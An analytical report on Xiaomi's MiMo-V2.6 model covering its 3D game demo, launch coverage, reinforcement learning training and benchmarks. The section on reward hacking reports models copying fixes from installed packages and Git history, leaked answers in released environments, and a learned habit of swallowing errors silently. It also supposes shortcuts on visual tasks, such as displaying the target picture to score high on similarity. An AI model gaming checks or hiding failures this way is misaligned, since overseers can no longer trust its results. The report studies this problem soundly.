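IT之家 and Artificial Analysis give the cache discount as a round 99%, which would make the total $1.83.

The assumptions are at least consistent with each other. With an average of 60,000 input tokens per call, a 90% cache rate means each call adds about 6,000 new tokens, which leaves room for the agent's previous reply and 4,000 tokens of tool results or pictures. The harness must drop or summarise old material to keep to that average, because an agent that kept all its replies for 80 calls would carry an average of 79,000 tokens of its own output alone.

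Caching has the largest effect on the bill. Xiaomi reports cache rates of up to 99% within a session and 95% across sessions in its tests of long tasks. The same run would cost $0.89 at a 99% cache rate and $11.14 with no caching. The cache works only while the start of the request stays the same, so a harness that put the current time at the top of every request would lose nearly all the benefit. Summarising old material causes a similar loss, but only on the next call.

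The run would cost about $0.62 with Flash for every call, and a team could save some money by using Flash for simple objects and Pro for the review. Xiaomi's half-price batch processing is meant for jobs that can wait, so it doesn't suit a loop in which each call depends on the previous result. If Max Mode multiplied the tokens by four or five here too, the run would cost $7 to $9.

On the current price list, UltraSpeed costs ten times as much as Pro for all three kinds of token, or about $18 for this run. 新智元 reported at launch that it cost three times as much, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* gives that as the promotional rate for the previous generation.

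### How long it might take

The time depends mostly on how fast the model generates tokens. Artificial Analysis lists 51 tokens a second for Pro, while Franzen reported 134, citing the same firm. The table shows how long 0.8 million output tokens would take at both speeds and at UltraSpeed's normal rate, assuming the agents generate tokens without a break.

| Output speed | Five agents in parallel | One agent | Cost of the run |
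|---|---|---|---|
| 51 tokens a second | 52 minutes | 4 hours 21 minutes | $1.82 |
| 134 tokens a second | 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | $1.82 |
| 500 tokens a second (UltraSpeed) | 5 minutes | 27 minutes | $18.18 |

Real agents have to wait for each other. The reviewer can't start until there is something to review, and the builders can't correct a fault until somebody reports it. If a quarter of the output had to come from one agent at a time, the 20 minutes would become 40.

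The table also leaves out the time for tools and rendering. If each call led to ten seconds of loading, running and taking screenshots, an agent with 80 calls would spend more than 13 minutes on these steps. This is a modest addition to the writing time at 51 tokens a second, but more than twice the writing time at UltraSpeed's rate. An UltraSpeed user would therefore pay ten times the price for a run that still took nearly twenty minutes.

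A run of this size is therefore hard to reconcile with the "few minutes" in Mehta's subheading. At 134 tokens a second, the agents could make only about 100 of the 400 calls in five minutes, even if they never stopped to run the game. Those calls might be enough for a first build and one or two repairs.

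## What the press reported

Six articles about the launch of MiMo-V2.6 appeared within about 28 hours, on 22 and 23 September Beijing time. Only Mehta, writing for the phone site Android Authority, made 3D games the main story. No reporter appears to have played either of Xiaomi's game worlds or made one with the model, then or since. Nearly everything the press reported about the games came from Xiaomi or a short clip.

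### How much attention the games got

In the text, Mehta treats the capability as Xiaomi's claim and writes that the company is "flaunting" it through Vibe World. The headline states without attribution that the model "builds 3D games on demand". The subheading adds Prince of Persia and the time of a few minutes, neither of which appears in the text. A reader who saw only the headline and subheading would come away with a much stronger claim than the one Mehta reports.

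Franzen's sentence about several agents is in the VentureBeat article's description, the short text that search engines and social networks show with a link. The article opens with the model's ranking, licence and price. Franzen interprets V2.6 as the latest step towards an "open agent stack", in which Xiaomi supplies the model, the coding agents, the harnesses, the training environments and the training software. If that is right, outsiders have a better chance of repeating the game demonstration than they would with a model alone, though it's unclear which of these parts Xiaomi used for it. Franzen also warns that Xiaomi's comparison of MiMo Code with Claude Code, a rival from Anthropic, was "vendor-reported and sensitive to configuration", a warning that would also apply to the games.

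新智元 described the city in the most detail and praised it most warmly. The city is the first example under a heading that means roughly "tested in practice", but the passage describes no test.

The other outlets reported little or nothing about games. Dotson's article for the technology site SiliconANGLE mentions them in part of one sentence, which credits Xiaomi's blog post with showing "how well" the model built game worlds and so takes the success for granted. Most of the article is about the kinds of input the model accepts, its scores and its price. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) is a three-paragraph news item that lists "3D spatial reasoning" among the new features but doesn't mention games. It concentrates on the ranking, which it labels as Xiaomi's comparison, and on the cost of training. The chapters of 雷峰网's report cover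 the architecture, the training system and the scoring of attempts. The French programming site Developpez featured complex coding and front-end design in the headline of *Xiaomi lance les modèles d'agents IA omnimodaux MiMo-V2.6*, and its summary discusses Chinese AI under export controls.

Most of these reporters focused on the model being cheap, downloadable and near the top of a ranking. That was reasonable, because anyone can look up the ranking on Artificial Analysis's site in a minute, whereas checking a game takes an afternoon and requires some software.

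### The source of each claim

The table covers the claims about 3D work. "Clip" means that someone could have made the judgement from a recording and that the article describes no other basis for it.

| Claim | Outlet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents build, inspect and refine a world | Franzen | Xiaomi's demonstration |
| Text, an image or a video is enough to start from | Franzen, Mehta | Xiaomi |
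| A Prince of Persia clone takes a few minutes | Mehta | None given |
| The model did well at building game worlds | Dotson | Xiaomi's blog post |
| V2.6 adds 3D spatial reasoning | TechNode | Xiaomi's news page |
| The city runs at a steady frame rate without obvious clipping | 新智元 | Clip |
| The city has a unified style | 新智元 | Clip |
| The model planned scene structure, reuse of objects and rendering load together | 新智元 | None given |
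| In 3D modelling, the model is a match for closed flagship models | 新智元 | None given, beside a clip of one truck |

新智元's judgement about style is the best supported of its four, because a viewer can see from a clip whether the colours and building shapes belong together. A comparison with closed models would require giving each of them the same prompt, and the article shows only MiMo's truck.

Elsewhere in the 新智元 article, a materials scientist at Peking University assesses the model's work on a chemistry problem, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert praises Xiaomi's openness about its training. The article has no comparable comment from a game developer on the city.

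### Whether anything supports "a few minutes"

Mehta mentions neither a trial nor a statement by Xiaomi about how long a game takes to build. The rest of the launch coverage adds little. 新智元 calls each round of the model's work extremely fast and says users can fit more rounds into the same time, but it gives no figure in minutes and doesn't use a game as the example. Franzen and Dotson report how fast the model produces text, which is only part of the build time.

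The figure may still be genuine, since it could come from Xiaomi's release page, which Mehta links to, or from the video in the article. But editors often write subheadings, so it could also be an editor's loose way of saying "quickly".

Even if the reported time were genuine, it would be unclear whether it ran until the first version worked or until the last correction, and whether it included failed attempts. The subheading names Pro rather than the faster UltraSpeed. By the earlier estimate, a few minutes is enough for a small first build and perhaps a repair or two, so the claim could be true, though it is unsupported.

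### What a clip can establish about frame rate

The clip in 新智元's article is a GIF, which makes it a poor way to judge frame rate. GIFs store how long to show each frame in whole hundredths of a second. Sixty frames per second would need 1.67 hundredths per frame, which the format can't store. Browsers generally slow down frames shorter than two hundredths, so the practical limit is 50 frames per second.

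This one probably runs much slower. Each picture is 550 by 309 pixels, or about 170,000 bytes before compression at one byte a pixel. If compression halved that, the file of about 7.3 megabytes would hold about 86 pictures. They would last nearly nine seconds at ten pictures a second, but less than two seconds at fifty.

If the GIF does run at ten frames a second, it can't show that the city ran at a steady 60. A game running at 20 would look just as smooth, because it would still draw a new frame for every picture in the GIF. A game that fell to five frames a second would look different, because every picture would appear twice, and so would one that froze for half a second. The clip is therefore some evidence against severe stuttering on whatever computer made the recording.

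The recording is also harder to judge if it was not live, because a program can draw each frame slowly, save it, and then play all the frames back at full speed, as is done for animated films. 华龙网's *一句话生成游戏场景、52分钟渲染出3D短片！大语言模型正集体“越界”物理世界* (2026), a survey from China's *National Business Daily*, describes a 3D short that a developer called Riley made with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ten graphics processors took 52 minutes to render it. The finished film presumably plays smoothly, but a player could not have walked around in a world that rendered so slowly. A smooth clip of Xiaomi's city could have been made the same way, though nothing suggests that it was.

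A proper measurement would list how long each frame took, along with the computer and the screen resolution. An average isn't enough. If 59 frames take 10 milliseconds each and one takes 410, the game draws 60 frames in one second, but the player still sees it freeze for almost half of that second.

### What a clip can establish about clipping

A single frame can reveal clipping, such as a beam sticking through a wall, but it can't be ruled out however many frames are checked, because another camera angle may still show it.

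The picture is also only 309 pixels high. If it shows 60 metres of city from top to bottom, each row of pixels covers about 19 centimetres. A beam that runs ten centimetres too far into a wall would be off by about half a pixel, too little to see.

Clipping is also most common where things move, such as when a character's arm goes through a door or the camera backs into a house. The passage in 新智元 describes a moving camera but no character. Clipping has few chances to occur in a city of stationary buildings seen mostly from a distance.

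新智元 reported "no obvious" dropped frames or clipping, which fairly describes what a viewer would notice in a small animation. The description is misleading only if readers think it comes from someone who played a game.

### Praise and doubt after the launch

The more probing coverage came later and was about AI-built games in general. 爱范儿's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), an essay the Chinese technology site published on 29 October, examines why companies now launch their models with a game. Its opening examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and users of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, but not from Xiaomi.

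The essay makes a good case for games as a test. As with the courtyard's key and gate, each part of a game can be correct alone while the game is unplayable. A web page can look good in a screenshot even if a button doesn't work, whereas a game's faults tend to show the first time the player moves, shoots or hits a wall. This supports Xiaomi's choice of demonstration, provided that somebody plays the game, because a clip can hide faults just as a screenshot can.

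爱范儿 also argues that games make the models look more capable than they are. The public internet is full of code for familiar kinds of game, so a model can reassemble conventions that appear many times in its training data. A palace adventure in the style of Prince of Persia is one of these familiar kinds. A browser prototype also doesn't need user accounts, online opponents or years of maintenance.

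The essay's most useful example is *Neon Palms*, a 3D city for driving and exploring that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made. According to the public record, the work took eleven rounds and 69 separate runs from 26 to 28 September, with up to six agents at once, though the video looks effortless. The agents processed about 4.07 billion tokens, most of them cached, and wrote about 3.2 million, which comes to roughly $1,512 at list prices. The version in the video also had small visual repairs and a special display mode that were added later. The benchmark for which the agents built the game still recorded many errors.

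*Neon Palms* is probably far more ambitious than anything a model could build in a few minutes, so it doesn't refute Mehta's subheading, but it shows how much work a smooth video can leave out. For more systematic evidence, 爱范儿 cites *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can build playable games from start to finish in a real game engine.

Some of the praise for AI-built games comes from people who have played them. 爱范儿 reports that the independent developer Simon Willison thinks models crossed a threshold in making games in October 2026. Willison had an earlier Claude model build *Battle Drones*, a strategy game with working combat and resource gathering, and found it dull. He then asked Opus 5.5 to make it much more fun, and the game now has seven maps and matches for two to four players. Someone watching a clip could have seen that the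 first version had combat, but would have had trouble telling that it was dull. Willison's verdict is some evidence that a strong model can produce a small playable game, but not that MiMo can, since MiMo is a different and weaker model.

A survey published on 华龙网 on 18 November covers Fable 5.2, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but not MiMo. It traces the improvement in 3D work to Astra's release in September, although Xiaomi had shown its tower defence game in March. The survey also quotes securities analysts who contrast Astra with world models because Astra builds scenes through code. MiMo also builds scenes this way.

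Among the businessmen in the survey, Huang Xiaohuang, chairman of the spatial design company Manycore, expects language models to become the entry point to AI systems but doubts they will do everything. He thinks they will need specialised models beside them. This applies to Vibe World too, since a game might need models that generate its 3D objects. Others are more impressed. Fu Sheng, chairman of the software company Cheetah Mobile, said that Fable 5.2 had made a game resembling the hit *Honor of Kings* in one night, after he had waited three years for such a game. One night is also much longer than a few minutes, but again this was a bigger game and a different model.

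### The missing reviews

No hands-on reviews of Vibe World from late September to early December 2026 have turned up, nor have any sceptical articles specifically about it or comments on it from game developers. IT之家's October item on WorkBuddy did not mention games.

This lack of coverage is only weak evidence that the capability disappoints. Users may have posted trials on forums and video sites without the press noticing, and several stronger models came out soon afterwards and drew attention away. Reviewers would also have trouble reproducing the two game worlds, because the harness and prompts Xiaomi used for them are unknown.

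A partial test would still be easy. Mehta reports that Xiaomi was releasing its desktop program widely for Windows and macOS at launch, and the prompts for the castle and the truck football are public. A reporter could enter the football prompt ten times, record how long each attempt takes, and try to score a goal in every version. Based on the earlier illustrative figure, the ten attempts would cost less than $20.

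## How the model was trained for visual and agentic work

Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 on tasks that included games and 3D scenes. The company lists them in its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6: Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement* (2026), the fullest account of the training. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of games or 3D scenes, or describe anyone playing the games.

Training had five stages, of which reinforcement learning was the fourth. The first, pretraining, gave the model its general knowledge. Pro was trained on 30 trillion tokens, only 3 trillion of them in the part that mixed pictures and sound with text, while Flash was trained on 48 trillion, with 22 trillion in that part. The second stage, mid-training, concentrated on records of agents at work and lengthened the context to a million tokens. The third was a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates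 good examples. The fifth, after reinforcement learning, was distillation from teacher models.

### One run for every kind of task

Xiaomi trained each model on all task types in a single reinforcement learning run, under the slogan "You Only RL Once". At each step, the model made 16 separate attempts, or rollouts, at each of 1,568 prompts, for a total of 25,088 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Graders scored the rollouts, and the training software then updated the model.

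Each model used 752,640 rollouts over 30 steps, so the two together used about 1.5 million. 新智元 gives about 750,000 in a sentence about both models, but that figure fits only one of them. The models must have made more attempts than these totals show, because the software discards any group of 16 attempts that all pass or all fail.

The run took less than six days and cost about $2.62 million for Pro and $0.85 million for Flash, according to 新智元. Pro's cost was roughly $3.50 per rollout. Generating the rollouts took 43.8% of the money, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%, or about $330,000. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning, not pretraining or building the tasks. Xiaomi showed the training live on a public web page. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) appeared three days before the release, so outsiders could follow the runs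 before they could try the model.

The table shows the mix of tasks. The rollout counts assume that the percentages refer to prompts.

| Task type | Share | Rollouts per step | Main way of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | 17,060 | Automated tests, plus a grader that judges quality |
| Visual design | 13% | 3,260 | Basic checks and comparison, or similarity to a picture |
| General agent work | 12% | 3,010 | Checklists, applied by code or a language model |
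| Security | 4% | 1,000 | Match with the type and place of a known crash |
| Instruction following | 3% | 750 | Not found |

Xiaomi calls the last type "context following". Visual design accounts for about 98,000 rollouts per model over the whole run. Coding has a much larger share, which should also help with games because interaction logic is ordinary code. Some coding tasks came from everyday requests by Xiaomi's employees.

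The average duration of a rollout varied by a factor of 66 across 25 sources of tasks, so most processors would sit idle if they all had to wait for the slowest rollout. To train on hour-long builds and five-minute repairs in the same run, the software updates the model on whichever rollouts have finished. It pauses the others during the update, then has the updated model continue them.

### Training across harnesses

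Xiaomi built stripped-down "mini-harnesses" to train the model in, and varied their instructions, tools and context management. It decided against training inside finished products such as MiMo Code because their long instructions contain many requirements that the score doesn't measure, and a model trained that way may learn to ignore those requirements. 新智元 reports that there were 21 mini-harnesses, but the technical report doesn't give a total.

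In one coding experiment, Xiaomi trained the model on four mini-harnesses and tested it on three it hadn't trained with, including Codex and Claude Code. The average success rate on these three rose from about 50% to 66%. This is encouraging for anyone who downloads the model and has to supply a harness, but the tests used software tasks, and a harness for 3D work needs other tools.

### How a score changes the model

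Xiaomi uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt at a prompt, called a rollout, with the other attempts at the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If nearly every attempt at a task passes, another pass provides little information about what the model should do differently.

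The usual formula is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the score of rollout i, R̄ is the average score of its group, and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose 5 of 16 rollouts pass and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.464, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.48 and each failure about −0.67.

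Xiaomi leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Each pass then gets +0.69 and each failure −0.31. The ratio between them is the same, so the change has little effect within this group, but it affects how much weight each group gets relative to the others. Without the division, the passes in a group with eight successes have a combined advantage of 4, against 0.94 for a group with a single success, a ratio of about 4.3. With the division, the ratio would be about 2.1. Xiaomi's version therefore gives relatively more weight to tasks the model solves about half the time, and less to tasks it rarely or almost always solves.

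### Separating the five passes

All five passing attempts still get +0.69, even if one is a neat repair and another changes twenty files unnecessarily. For most coding tasks, Xiaomi adds an agent as a grader. It examines all 16 attempts together, can run further tests, and ranks the passing ones by five criteria, such as whether the change is small and whether it has side effects.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe how the ranking then moves credit between the passes without changing the total. Each pass gets a quality factor fᵢ between 0 and 1. Its new advantage is λfᵢAᵢ, where λ is the same for all passes:

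λ = ΣAⱼ / ΣfⱼAⱼ

The sums run over the passing rollouts. With the made-up quality factors below, λ is 1.67.

| Passing rollout | Quality factor | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | +0.69 | +1.15 |
| Second | 0.8 | +0.69 | +0.92 |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | +0.69 | +0.46 |
| Fifth | 0.2 | +0.69 | +0.23 |

The passes' total advantage stays at about 3.44, and the 11 failures each keep their −0.31. If the grader only reduced the credit for weaker passes, the failures would outweigh the successes, and Xiaomi found that this can make the model's output increasingly random. In practice, Xiaomi also caps λ and then shifts all 16 advantages slightly so that they average zero.

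For tasks that the model nearly always solves, an agent studies several earlier attempts and writes criteria specific to the task. A grader then uses these criteria to score each new rollout on its solution and its behaviour. The final score is the test result multiplied by these two scores, so the model can still learn from a group of 16 rollouts that all pass. A passing rollout scored 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72, one scored 0.5 and 0.6 gets 0.30, and a failing rollout gets zero regardless of the other two scores.

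Xiaomi tested the online grader by training Flash on coding tasks alone, with and without the grader. Without it, the attempts grew much longer and the success rate became hard to improve. The model also developed habits such as "exception swallowing", catching an error and carrying on without reporting it. In a game, that would remove the messages a harness needs to find faults. With the grader, the success rate was still improving at step 52.

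### Learning to make things that look good

Visual tasks rarely have a pass-or-fail test. In the technical report, Xiaomi divides them into open-ended design and replication of a given picture. Both categories include websites, interactive applications, games, 3D scenes, slides and videos.

For open-ended design, the grader first checks whether each attempt runs, follows the instructions, has an intact layout, and meets a basic standard of appearance. Xiaomi revised these criteria until they were stable, then added a step in which the grader compares the rendered results of all attempts at the same prompt and picks out the clearly stronger and weaker ones.

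For the castle with the light shows, suppose 4 of 16 attempts don't run and score 0. Of the 12 that run, the grader rates 3 clearly better than the rest and 2 clearly worse. If the best 3 score 1.0, the middle 7 score 0.7 and the worst 2 score 0.4, the average for all 16 is 0.54. (Xiaomi hasn't published the actual values.) The best castles then have an advantage of +0.46 and the middle ones +0.16, but the worst two get −0.14 even though they run. With the basic checks alone, all 12 would have had the same positive advantage.

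Comparing two results is probably also more reliable than marking each out of ten, since most people find it easier to choose between two castles than to say whether one deserves a seven. But the model learns the grader's preferences, and the grader may still prefer a castle with a broken light switch unless the basic checks include pressing the switch. Xiaomi doesn't specify whether they do.

The similarity measures that mostly decide the score of a copy, such as the difference between corresponding pixels, are cheap and give the same answer every time. They can also be misleading. Suppose the target is a white page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with one black button of 200 by 50. A simple measure takes the average difference in brightness over all the pixels and subtracts it from 100%:

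| Mistake in the copy | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Button ten pixels too far to the right | 99.9% |
| Button missing | 99.0% |
| Background very slightly grey (245 instead of 255) | 96.1% |

By this measure, a background that few people would notice is worse than a missing button. That may be why Xiaomi adds a language model to judge the picture as a whole.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training works for websites. Xiaomi ran it on its distilled 9-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 web development tasks, and the model's score on an internal test of website building rose from 64.0 to 72.4. Imitating MiMo's work beforehand had raised the score by only 2.3 points. The test tasks were the same kind as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to 3D.

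### Teachers for tasks that are hard to score

Xiaomi found it hard to score attempts reliably during training in some areas, including long game development, scientific research and robotics. For these it used distillation, in which one model learns from another model's evaluations of its output. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced an earlier form of the method.

The team first trains a teacher on synthetic demonstrations of the task. The student then starts partway through a demonstration and writes the next turn itself. A demonstration with 40 turns provides 40 starting points, and 雷峰网 points out that the student can practise the fortieth turn without regenerating the previous 39.

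Suppose a demonstration shows an agent building the courtyard, and the record has just reached the screenshot with the floating staircase. The student writes its own reply. The teacher reads the same record and works out how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. In the usual version of this method, the training signal for a token y after the history h is:

log π_teacher(y | h) − log π_student(y | h)

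If the student had a 20% chance of setting the staircase's height to 0 and the teacher had a 60% chance, the signal is log 3, or +1.10, and the student becomes more likely to make that repair. If the student had a 50% chance of adding another lamp and the teacher only 5%, the signal is −2.30.

The student thus gets feedback on every token, and nobody has to score a finished game. But the feedback is only as good as the teacher, and a teacher that has learned to produce attractive games with stuck gates will train the student to do the same. Starting from a demonstration also keeps the student close to situations the teacher can handle, but gives it less practice in recovering from a long series of its own mistakes.

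Xiaomi doesn't identify the model that wrote the demonstrations. Its identity is a sensitive question because Anthropic has accused Xiaomi of "illegal distillation", meaning training on output from Anthropic's Claude models without permission. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder, links the accusation to user conversations that passed through the agent programs OpenClaw and OpenCode. Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026) gives the number of private requests as 400,000. Neither outlet links the accusation to games.

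### Games, screenshots and subagents in training

The training covered at least the general elements of the demonstration Franzen describes. The model practised on games and 3D scenes, and its teachers covered long game projects. The agents also looked at images as they worked. Xiaomi says repeated screenshots could bring a single rollout to several gigabytes, but it doesn't say whether the screenshots showed games or ordinary web pages.

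According to its description, the training software can store parallel conversations from several subagents as parts of one rollout, but the share of tasks that used subagents is unknown. GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the model writes in a rollout, so it can penalize one subagent for another's mistake. Suppose five subagents build the courtyard, one misspells `hasKey`, and the gate fails a test as a result. All five get the same negative advantage, including the one that built a perfect staircase. Xiaomi corrects for some local errors, such as badly formed tool calls, but a misspelt variable is valid code and would not trigger that correction.

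Xiaomi doesn't connect any of these tasks with Vibe World, so we can only infer that this training produced the skills in the demonstration. The inference is fairly strong for building scenes and judging their appearance. It is weaker for coordinating several agents and making rules that work in play, because nothing in the account shows that Xiaomi rewarded either in a game.

Outsiders can't repeat this part of the training with what Xiaomi has released. The public environments contain about 3,000 tasks in coding, 2,000 in web development, 1,000 each in security and office work, and some in music. A web development task could ask for a 3D page, but the examples in the technical report are ordinary websites, such as one for a software studio.

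### Reward hacking and the leaked answers

A model in training learns whatever raises its score, even when that isn't what the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In Xiaomi's early experiments, the model often looked up an existing fix instead of working one out. To fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, for example, it installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

In response, Xiaomi wrote examples in which the model notices such a mistake and corrects its course, and added them to mid-training. It cut the coding environments off from the internet and deleted leftover files and later entries in the Git history, the record of every change to a program. An agent then searched for remaining ways to cheat, and the team repaired the environments until the agent found none. During the run, a confirmed cheat scored zero. In the example with five passes, exposing one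 of them as a cheat would change its advantage from +0.69 to −0.25.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, or at most about 500 rollouts per step. That figure excludes any cheating the graders missed.

Two-thirds of the environments that Xiaomi released had leaks in their Git logs, according to CMLKevin and Sun (2026) in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*. The figure appears to come from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, since they link to its blog post on reward hacking in MiMo. It presumably refers to the coding tasks, in which case about 2,000 of the 3,000 would be affected. CMLKevin and Sun plan to offer such audits to Chinese labs, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. But *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes agents its team trained on public environments, independently reports reference solutions on a Git branch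 in MiMo's coding environment. No reply from Xiaomi has turned up.

This is hard to reconcile with the cleaning Xiaomi describes. Perhaps the company packaged the public versions separately and skipped a step, or perhaps the cleaning missed some branches in the training versions as well. In the second case, the model could have copied answers during training, though a leak doesn't prove that it did, and the 2% figure would depend on whether the graders noticed any copying.

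Other teams have had the same problem. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models retrieved repairs from Git history and copied code from leftover build folders. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard problems in an environment with no answer to find, and nearly all of them searched for one anyway. Gui attributes this habit to training in leaky environments. If so, a leak can affect a model's behavior long after training.

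Xiaomi's published examples cover only the repair of existing software, and the shortcuts would be different for visual tasks. An agent asked to copy a picture could display the original itself and get a nearly perfect similarity score. An agent asked to build a game could put all its effort into the opening view, if the grader is shown only that view. Xiaomi may well have guarded against both, but it hasn't described how.

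## What outside tests of the model measure

Xiaomi wrote and graded the tasks behind its own success rates, and some of the public versions revealed their answers, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. The published results for MiMo-V2.6 mostly cover office work, programming and web design, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it builds 3D games.

### The Intelligence Index

At release, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests run by Artificial Analysis. This put it first among the 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, whose median score was 18. According to 新智元, the best closed models scored higher, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 52.8 and Claude Opus 5 at 50.7. Grok 4.7, released the same day as MiMo, also scored 46.

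The previous model, V2.5-Pro, scored 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. If both models use the same pretrained base, further training alone added 20 points. That is good evidence for Xiaomi's account of where the improvement came from. The leaked answers were for Xiaomi's training tasks, so memorising them would not help much on these tests.

The table lists the ten tests in version 4.3.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis used for the score of 46.

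| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos for long business projects |
| GDPval-AA | Carry out work tasks from 44 occupations |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across several simulated apps |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex technical work from the command line |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions |
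| GDP.pdf | Reason over long professional documents |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making them up |
| AA-LCR | Draw conclusions from documents of up to 100,000 tokens |

None of the outside tests involves building a game. Terminal-Bench is probably the closest to writing interaction logic, because automated tests check whether what the model produces works.

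AA-Briefcase is closer to the way an agent builds a world. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the agent has up to 500 turns in an isolated computer environment without internet access. It can run code and, if the model accepts images, view them. An agent could therefore make a slide, look at it and move a chart that covers the title, much as it might look at a courtyard and lower a floating staircase. But a slide has no depth and no player moving through it, and the agent has no tool for starting subagents.

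The score is good evidence that MiMo can write code and keep working through a long task. A model without those abilities would be unlikely to build much of a game. The score provides very little evidence about whether the model can put objects such as staircases in the right place, and no evidence about whether five copies of it would spell a shared name in the code, such as `hasKey`, the same way.

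### The model's standing in December 2026

MiMo-V2.6-Pro has since lost first place. On 20 October, IT之家 still repeated Xiaomi's description of it as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, the voting site Arena added Kimi K3.1 Pro to its web development board. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model by 3 December, about three months behind the best closed models. MiMo is therefore second at best among open-weight models on those scores.

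The gap between the two is harder to establish because the index has changed. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests, and still none of them is a game. It drops GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, revises several older tests, and adds a set of scientific command-line tasks and FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. A score of 46 on the old version can't be compared with a score on the new one, and no new score for MiMo-V2.6-Pro has been found.

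Raschka's online gallery, which compares the designs of language models, keeps the old and new scores in separate fields for this reason. On 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total on version 5.0. A total can also hide large differences between skills. Mistral Large 4, one of the 15, scored 26.0 overall, but Raschka's breakdown gives it 40.6 for knowledge work and 18.9 for coding. The coding score is more useful to somebody choosing a model to write a game.

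### Votes between websites

Design Arena comes closer to testing how a game looks. Its users ask for a website, an app or a game, then choose between the results without knowing which model made each one. Design Arena's *Methodology* describes a tournament of four models. Users compare the first model's result with the second's, and the third's with the fourth's. They then compare the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, and a fifth vote breaks the remaining tie, presumably for second place.

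The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Sacra, an investment research firm, says it displays on an Elo-style scale like the one for chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of votes equal to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64%.

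新智元 reported three sets of ranks for MiMo-V2.6 on 23 September:

| Category | Among open models | Among all models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, overall | 3rd | 8th |
| Websites | 2nd | 4th |
| Web apps built by agents | 2nd | 6th |

These results are strong for a cheap model and are consistent with Xiaomi's emphasis on visual design in training. The article highlights the models that MiMo beat, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models from the same companies, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were already available, and the article doesn't report that MiMo beat those.

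The ranks may also be less precise than they look. Sacra says a reliable rating needs around 200 comparisons. Even with 200 votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, or almost 50 rating points. 新智元 doesn't say how many votes MiMo's ranks are based on, and its article appeared within two days of the release, so fourth place could easily have become second or seventh as more people voted.

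Another reason for some caution is that Design Arena's main paying customers are the AI companies whose models it ranks, as Sacra points out. Sacra presents this as a risk to the site's credibility rather than as evidence of bias.

A model's high rank for building websites only partly indicates how well it builds games. Both need readable text, sensible colours and code that runs in a browser. But websites usually have no physics and rarely have invisible collision boxes that can block the user.

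### Votes on games and 3D scenes

Design Arena has categories for games and 3D assets, which would be much better evidence. For games and full web apps, each model works as an agent in the same kind of sandbox, where it can write files, run commands, search the web and generate media. It then publishes the result for people to try. Since all the models get the same tools, differences in votes should mostly reflect the models, not the harness.

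No rank for MiMo-V2.6 has turned up in either category. The only available figure for games comes from an older post, dated June 2026 and listed on Backlist, in which Design Arena ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second for game development. Its rating of 1368 put it six places and 29 points above its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Under the rating formula, a 29-point lead corresponds to winning 54% of direct comparisons. So even if MiMo ranked six places above a rival, players might hardly notice the difference.

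The votes would also depend on how long people played, and the rating combines votes from short and long sessions. One model might build a handsome courtyard whose gate never opens, and another a plain courtyard whose gate works. Voters who look around for ten seconds will probably prefer the handsome one, while those who find the key and walk to the gate will probably prefer the plain one.

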